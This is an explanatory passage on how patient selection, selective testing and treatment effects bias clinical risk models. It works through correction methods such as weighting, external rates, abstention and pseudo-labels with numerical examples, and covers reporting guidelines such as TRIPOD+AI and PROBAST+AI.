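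These are raw rates, and the two groups may have come to hospital with different illnesses, so they don't prove undertesting. But if infections were equally common in both groups and doctors found them in proportion to these testing rates, a model that counted untested patients as uninfected would predict a risk about 14% lower for Black patients. Testing rates for troponin, a blood test for heart damage, were almost the same (8.6% and 8.7%), so the size of the problem depends on which test defines the outcome.

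### When a predictor exists only for tested patients

A test can also supply one of a model's predictors. The Kidney Failure Risk Equation estimates the chance that someone with chronic kidney disease will develop kidney failure within two or five years. Its usual version requires age, sex, a blood measure of how well the kidneys filter, and the amount of the protein albumin in the urine. If a patient hasn't had the urine test, a doctor can't calculate the risk with this version and researchers can't include the patient in a study of it.

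*Selection and Collider Restriction Bias Due to Predictor Availability in Prognostic Models* (Delord, 2026) argues that testing only some patients can distort risk scores. It cites a review of 59 studies from 24 countries, in which 81.3% of patients with chronic kidney disease had their kidney filtration monitored but only 47.4% had the urine test. A recent British audit found that about 30% of patients with moderate to severe disease had the urine test each year. In the United States, about 17% of adults at risk of the disease did.

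Delord uses causal diagrams to separate two situations. In the simpler one, doctors order the urine test when the disease seems severe, so the study population is sicker than the target population. Delord thinks the predictors' weights may still be right for that sicker population. In the other, doctors order the test because of poor filtration or other signs of danger, such as symptoms or diabetes. Having a urine result is then a collider, so studying only tested patients can distort all the associations between the predictors and kidney failure.

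Suppose that 20% of patients have warning signs that nobody records, whether their filtration is fairly good or poor. With fairly good filtration, 5% of patients with warning signs and 1% of the others develop kidney failure, for an overall risk of 1.8%. With poor filtration, the risks are ten times as high, so the total is 18%. Doctors test everyone with poor filtration. Among patients with fairly good filtration, they test 80% of those with warning signs and 10% of the rest. The tested patients with fairly good filtration therefore have a risk of 3.7%, and poor filtration seems to raise the risk fivefold when it actually raises it tenfold. If the clinic later starts testing everyone, a model trained on the earlier results will predict a 3.7% risk for patients who would previously have gone untested, when their true risk is 1.2%.

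The urine result itself would correct part of this error, because patients with warning signs probably have more albumin in their urine. Delord's article doesn't show how much error would remain in the real equation, because it is a short conceptual argument with no patient data or experiment. It cites several validation studies in which the equation predicted kidney failure well, but those studies could only include patients who had the necessary test results, so they don't refute the objection.

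Researchers can keep everyone in the data by assuming a value for a missing test result. *Kidney function and kidney failure prediction in a large multiethnic population* (2026), using records from the Israeli health organization Clalit, assumed that people without urine albumin data did not have raised albumin. This is reasonable if doctors skip the test mainly in people whose kidneys seem healthy. But if 1,000 people have no result and 100 of them have raised albumin, the model treats those 100 like people with a normal result and probably understates their risk. Mixing them into the normal group also makes a normal result look slightly more dangerous than it is. Recording "not tested" as a separate category would avoid that mixing, but the category's meaning would change whenever doctors changed their reasons for ordering the test.

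## Can the error be corrected when the missing patients stay missing?

Developers who can't recover the missing patients can still try to correct for their absence. Every method relies on an assumption about either how patients were selected or how many of the missing patients had the outcome. Most methods also need information about people outside the study population, which a file of hospital admissions doesn't contain.

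### Counting some patients more heavily

Inverse probability weighting weights each included patient by 1 divided by the chance that such a patient was included. Suppose 100 younger and 100 older people have pneumonia, and five of the younger and 20 of the older ones die, so the true death rate is 12.5%. A hospital admits 20 of the younger people, one of whom dies, and 80 of the older ones, 16 of whom die, so the death rate in its records is 17%. Each younger patient had a 20% chance of admission and therefore counts five times, while each older patient had an 80% chance and counts 1.25 times. The weighted records contain five deaths among 100 younger people and 20 among 100 older people, which matches the original population.

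The weights restored the right mix of ages, but the risk within each age group was already correct. If the risk within a group is wrong, weights based on the model's own predictors can't correct it. In Example A, 64% of the patients with the risk factor stayed in the data, so weighting would count each of them about 1.56 times. The 640 patients become 1,000 and the 24 deaths become 37.5, but the risk is still 3.75% instead of the true 13.2%.

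Weights that also accounted for severity would work. Only 10% of the severe cases with the factor stayed in the data, so each of the 40 who remained counts ten times, and their 12 deaths become 120. The 12 deaths among mild cases count once, because doctors transferred no mild cases. The total is 132 deaths among 1,000 patients, or 13.2%. But this estimate depends heavily on those 40 people. It would be 10.2% if nine of them had died and 16.2% if 15 had.

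If doctors had transferred every severe case with the factor, weighting could not help, because no such cases would remain to count more heavily. The remaining patients would have a risk of 2% under any weights. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, point out that medical decisions often come close to this. A patient either has the symptoms that justify a test or doesn't, so the chance of testing is near 0 or 1, and the few exceptions get very large weights.

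Schubert and colleagues tried weighting in their simulation of selective testing, where doctors respond to a warning sign that the model isn't given. To make the tested patients stand in for the untested ones, they gave, for example, a tested patient who had a 20% chance of being tested a weight of 4 (80% divided by 20%). They trained models on ten simulated data sets of 30,000 patients each and evaluated them on the untested patients in ten more. The table gives the average results, including the Brier score, for which lower is better.

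| Training method | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| No weights | 0.378 | 0.325 |
| Weights based on the ECG signal | 0.378 | 0.325 |
| Weights based on the ECG signal and the warning sign | 0.638 | 0.183 |
| No weights, trained only on disease the ECG can show | 0.638 | 0.214 |

Weights based on the ECG signal made no difference, for the same reason as in Example A. The successful weights used the true testing probabilities, which no hospital knows. However, the model itself still predicted from the ECG signal alone, so developers could base the weights on information that is available for past patients but not when a doctor needs the prediction. For example, they could read the notes of a sample of patients to find out why doctors ordered the test.

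The last method doesn't need testing probabilities, but it needs records that distinguish visible from hidden disease. Its predicted risks were less accurate because they left out the hidden cases.

### Borrowing selection probabilities from national data

National statistics can sometimes show how likely people were to be admitted to hospital, which a hospital's own records can't. Learoyd, Nicholas and colleagues (2024), in *Application of information from external data to correct for collider bias*, explain how they calculated the weights that removed the apparent protection of Black patients in South London. They used published results from OpenSAFELY, a platform for analysing the records of English family practices. Among people who survived the first wave, 0.126% of White adults and 0.238% of Black adults had been admitted with COVID-19. They assumed that 90% of those who died had been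 in hospital, whatever their ethnicity. A White survivor in the hospital data therefore counts about 794 times, a Black survivor about 420 times, and a patient who died only 1.1 times.

Under the selection formula, the interaction between ethnicity and death is (0.9 × 0.00126) / (0.00238 × 0.9), or 0.53, so correcting with these weights should multiply the odds ratio by about 1.9. The hazard ratio rose by a factor of 1.7, from 0.63 to 1.06. The assumed 90% cancels out, which explains why the assumption hardly mattered, even though official figures showed that only 72% to 82% of Londoners who died of COVID-19 had died in hospital.

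The percentage of dying people who reached a hospital cancels out of the hazard ratio only if it is the same in every ethnic group. Learoyd and colleagues had no data on whether it was, although their result was most sensitive to this percentage. News reports had suggested that some groups were reluctant to go to hospital, so the researchers also tried lower percentages for minority groups, and the hazard ratios rose substantially. By the formula, if 60% of the Black people who died had reached a hospital and 90% of the White people who died had, the corrected hazard ratio would be about 1.6 instead of 1.06.

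The weights also changed which risk the study measured. The figures 0.126% and 0.238% are shares of all adults, most of whom had never been infected, so the corrected hazard ratio compares groups on their combined risk of catching COVID-19 and dying of it. Correcting the risk of death after infection would require knowing the chance of hospital admission among infected people.

Chance may also explain part of the original finding. When the researchers added patients from the second wave, adjusting for age, medical history and other factors alone brought the hazard ratio to 0.91, and weighting then raised it to 1.29 (confidence interval 0.87 to 1.93). The method is useful for finding out how much selection could matter, but I would not trust it to give a precise risk.

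### Using a known disease rate

Sometimes nobody knows each patient's chance of being tested, but public health statistics show how common the disease is overall. Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2023), in *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing*, used such a figure to predict breast cancer in 54,746 women aged 45 or under in UK Biobank. Over ten years, 51% of the women had a mammogram, and 3% of those were diagnosed with breast cancer. From these figures alone, the share of all women in the study with cancer could be anywhere from 1.5%, if no untested woman had it, to 50.5%, if every untested woman did. According to national statistics, the share is about 2%, which implies that about 1% of the untested women had cancer.

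Their model consists of two linked equations:

risk score = weighted sum of recorded predictors + unrecorded factors

testing score = α × risk score + weighted sum of other influences on testing

A logistic curve turns the first score into a probability of cancer and the second into a probability of having a mammogram. The number α measures how closely testing follows risk. The unrecorded factors, such as pain that a doctor notices, raise both scores, so the model can allow for a higher risk in tested women than in untested women with the same records.

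Many combinations of values would fit the data about equally well, so the researchers added two constraints. The average risk had to be 2%, and some predictors could affect testing only by affecting risk. They didn't apply the second constraint to genetic risk, ethnicity, socioeconomic factors or age. Age can affect testing directly because Britain invites women to screening from the age of 50.

Without the 2% constraint, the model estimated that breast cancer risk rises and then falls with age, which contradicts what is known about the disease. The error arose because young women who have mammograms are unusually likely to have cancer. With the constraint, the model learned a more accurate age trend.

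Balachandar and colleagues could also check the model's predictions for some of the untested women, who came back for a later visit. Among these women, 4.1% of the fifth with the highest predicted risk had developed breast cancer during the later period, compared with 1.6% of the lowest fifth. The AUC was 0.63, the same as for tested women and similar to that of established breast cancer models. Such a check is rare in studies of selective labels. It supports the model's ranking more than its predicted risks, because the diagnoses came after the original ten years and only from women who returned.

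In simulations, both constraints generally made the estimates more precise and accurate, but the simulated data followed the same equations as the model. With real patients, the unrecorded factors may behave differently, and a national cancer rate may be too high for healthy volunteers.

The method also requires predictor values for the untested people. Developers who only have data on hospital admissions could use a known death rate to correct the average prediction, but in Example B that correction left the predicted risk for patients with asthma at a third of its true value. They would also need the true death rate among patients with asthma.

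### Predicting only for familiar patients

Predictions can also be limited to patients who resemble the study population. Chauhan and colleagues propose T-Net, which trains two neural networks. The first distinguishes included patients from excluded ones by their predictors, and the second, trained on the included patients, predicts the outcome. T-Net gives a prediction for a new patient only if the first network classifies the patient as similar to the study population. A clinician assesses everyone else without the model. A variant called MT-Net does both tasks with a single network.

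The researchers tested T-Net on a diabetes health survey and on Mexican COVID-19 records, after removing some patients' outcomes. They compared each method with an ideal case, a model tested only on the kind of patients it was trained on. Averaged over data sets of different sizes, T-Net's AUC was always within 0.005 of the ideal. The AUCs of methods that made predictions for everyone differed from the ideal by up to 0.227. Some standard corrections did worse than no correction, and filling in the missing outcomes with statistical estimates did worst.

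This comparison favours T-Net, because the researchers scored it only on patients for whom it made a prediction. It avoids errors for unfamiliar patients by making no prediction, but it doesn't correct their predicted risk. This can still be valuable. In fully simulated data, three of the usual corrections were almost perfect for included patients but little better than guessing for excluded ones, so making no prediction for the excluded patients would have been safer.

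T-Net assumes that the recorded predictors determine who is included. In Example A they don't, so the first network would estimate a 64% chance of inclusion for everyone with the risk factor and probably accept them all. The second network would then predict a risk of 3.75%.

Refusals could also fall mainly on disadvantaged groups. Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge this, but consider referral to a clinician better than a harmful prediction.

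### Estimating the missing test results

Chang and Wiens address data in which developers have counted untested patients as healthy. They first train a model only on tested patients and use it to estimate each untested patient's probability of disease. They then retrain the model on the test results and these estimates together, and repeat the estimation and retraining until the predictions stabilize.

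A second model estimates each patient's chance of being tested. The method lowers the provisional probabilities most where testing is common, because the original labels tend to make heavily tested groups look sicker. For example, one round of training would lower a provisional probability from 30% to about 23% for an untested patient of a kind that doctors nearly always test. For a patient of a kind that doctors never test, it would stay at 30%, because the data contain nothing to correct it.

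In one simulation, doctors tested a quarter of the patients, and one group had half as much disease as the other but was twice as likely to be tested. The researchers repeated the simulation with different relationships between the predictors and the disease. The median AUC was 0.787 with the new method and 0.657 when they counted untested patients as healthy. Training only on tested patients gave a slightly higher median, 0.815, but was less reliable, with a worst result of 0.623 compared with 0.768 for the new method.

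They also used hospital records of 5,301 patients to predict sepsis. About 90% of these patients had a blood culture, so the researchers treated the recorded diagnoses as correct and then hid some of them according to invented testing rules. In the setting they highlight, the new method had a median AUC of 0.620, compared with 0.593 for the next best method and 0.633 for a model trained on all the diagnoses.

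These tests measured how well the models ranked patients. They did not measure calibration, which could suffer because the method deliberately lowers some probabilities. They also assumed that the doctors had no relevant information missing from the data, so the method has not been tested on the problem in the ECG study, where doctors probably did have such information.

### Repairing the asthma term by hand

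A medical expert might know the right answer when the data can't provide it. Caruana and colleagues list several ways to stop a pneumonia model from treating asthma as protective. To compare them, suppose that 50 of 1,000 inpatients with asthma die (5%), as do 900 of 9,000 inpatients without it (10%). Suppose also that the two groups' recorded data are otherwise alike, and that 10% is the correct risk at home for people without asthma.

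The true risk at home for people with asthma might be 20% if intensive care explains the pattern, 10% if milder illness does, or 5% if asthma really protects people. The hospital records would be identical in all three cases.

| Repair | Predicted risk with asthma |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Remove asthma as a predictor | 9.5% |
| Redraw its effect so that asthma doubles the odds of death | 18% |
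| Record every patient with asthma as having died | 100% |
| Retrain without the patients who have asthma | 10% |

Removing asthma as a predictor works well if asthma has no effect, but leaves the prediction at less than half the true risk if intensive care caused the pattern. It may not even remove the pattern, because a retrained model could use wheezing and chronic lung disease, which were also among the 46 predictors, to identify many of the same patients.

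Redrawing the effect is the only repair in the table that brings the predicted risk close to 20%, but an expert has to choose how much to raise the risk score. In an additive model, raising the score by 0.5 takes a patient's predicted risk from 11% to 17%, and raising it by 1 takes it to 25%. Held-out data can't show which increase is right, because the unedited model would fit them better.

Recording every patient with asthma as a death would make the model recommend admission for all of them. That may be acceptable if the hospital has enough beds, but the predicted risk would no longer be meaningful, and the model would also assign a higher risk to people who wheeze without having asthma. Caruana and colleagues call it unfortunate that this repair confuses care with death. A milder repair would count only patients who needed rescue in intensive care, as the 2005 study of "dire outcomes"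 did. This works if doctors used intensive care because patients were deteriorating, but it overstates the risk if they used it as a precaution.

Retraining the model without asthma patients excludes a group that may be at high risk, and this kind of exclusion causes selection bias. The model would then score patients with asthma like everyone else and could again predict half their true risk. This repair is safe only if doctors never use the model for patients with asthma.

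A readable model makes these edits easy, but choosing among them requires knowing why the recorded risk was low. Until someone knows that, the safest course is probably to give no prediction for patients with asthma and leave the decision to the doctor.

### Predicting risk under a stated treatment

When treatment has lowered the recorded risk, the principled solution is to change what the model predicts. An ordinary model estimates P(Y=1 | x), the risk under the care such patients usually received. A doctor deciding whether to send a patient home needs P(Y^home=1 | x), the risk if that patient is treated at home.

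Suppose 100 patients with asthma have the same recorded predictors. Doctors send 80 to intensive care, where four die, and keep 20 on an ordinary ward, where four die. A model that ignores treatment predicts a risk of 8%, which is correct only while doctors keep sending 80% of such patients to intensive care. A model that accounts for treatment could predict 5% with intensive care and 20% without it.

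Those two figures are valid only under demanding conditions. The data must show which treatment each patient received and when it began. Among patients with the same recorded predictors, the choice of treatment must be unrelated to their underlying risk. This condition fails if doctors kept the 20 mildest cases on the ward, because the other 80 would have had a risk above 20% there. Some patients of every kind must also have received each treatment.

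The Pittsburgh inpatient data don't meet these conditions, because they contain no record of intensive care and no patients treated at home. No method could estimate the risk at home from those data alone. The PORT data did include people treated at home, but the doctors seem to have noticed signs of risk that weren't in the recorded variables.

Randomized trials can supply the missing information. If a trial shows that hospital care halves the risk of death, a recorded risk of 15% in hospital suggests a risk of 30% at home, provided the benefit is the same for all kinds of patients. Caruana and colleagues note that changing or randomizing care just to collect better data is usually unethical. A trial is easier to justify for patients whose doctors are unsure which treatment is better.

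Developers who predict risk under a stated treatment still have to correct for the absence of the sickest people if those people left the data before treatment began.

### Collecting the missing outcomes

The best remedy is often to find out what happened to the people left out. In Example B, 83,350 of the 100,000 people with pneumonia stay at home, and 612 of them die. If family practices record who had pneumonia, researchers could find all 612 deaths by linking those records to the death register, without contacting anyone. The register alone isn't enough, because it doesn't list the people who had pneumonia and survived.

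Where linkage is impossible, researchers could follow all 5,500 people with asthma at home and a random 5% of the others, counting each of the others 20 times. These weights are reliable because the researchers chose the sampling rates. They would find about 47 deaths at home among people with asthma. Adding the 198 in hospital gives 245 deaths among 10,000 people with asthma, the true risk of 2.45%. A 5% sample of everyone at home would include only about 275 people with asthma, of whom about two would die, far too few to estimate their risk.

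Random testing can reveal missing diagnoses in the same way. It is reasonable for a cheap, safe blood test but hard to justify for a procedure such as heart catheterization. In such cases, Schubert and colleagues recommend evaluating models against untested patients' later health or other independent information.

Before relying on a model, a hospital can also run it silently, recording a prediction for every patient without showing it to the doctors. Chang and Wiens call for this kind of evaluation before anyone uses their method in patient care. If the hospital includes everyone who arrives and follows those it sends home, it can compare predicted and observed risk across all the patients the model is meant for. A silent trial can't show what would have happened under different care, because the doctors still decide whom to treat. If they admit every patient with asthma, the trial can't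 show how such patients would do at home.

### What guidelines ask about participants

Under the TRIPOD+AI reporting guideline, researchers should describe where their data came from and how representative they are, the setting and dates, the eligibility criteria, and any treatments patients received. Collins and colleagues state in its glossary that test data should represent the people on whom doctors will use the model, and that training data ideally should too. Researchers can follow the checklist fully and still publish a model based on the wrong patients, as long as they describe those patients clearly.

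*PROBAST+AI*, a companion tool described by Moons, Damen and colleagues (2025), is for judging whether the patients were suitable. It has 16 questions about how developers built a model and 18 about how they tested it, and each part begins with questions about participants and data sources. According to *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care*, a review that used the tool, these opening questions cover where the data came from, how researchers collected them and whether they are representative.

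Moons and colleagues distinguish risk of bias from applicability, which are easy to confuse. Risk of bias refers to systematic error in a model's measured performance for its target population, while applicability is how well the study fits the reader's intended use. A careful test on inpatients could therefore have a low risk of bias for inpatient care but poor applicability for a family doctor.

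The original 2019 version of the tool already included the question of whether all inclusions and exclusions of participants were appropriate. Many studies would do poorly on this question. Chauhan and colleagues cite a review of 152 studies of machine learning models, 63 of which had an unrepresentative study population or gave too little information to tell.

Regulators ask for something similar in more general terms. In their 2021 principles of good machine learning practice, the American, Canadian and British medical device regulators call for study participants and data sets that represent the intended patients. The European Union's AI Act requires "sufficiently representative" data for high-risk systems. Neither text makes clear which characteristics have to match. A data set could have the right mix of ages, sexes and ethnic groups and still include no patients whom a doctor sent home.
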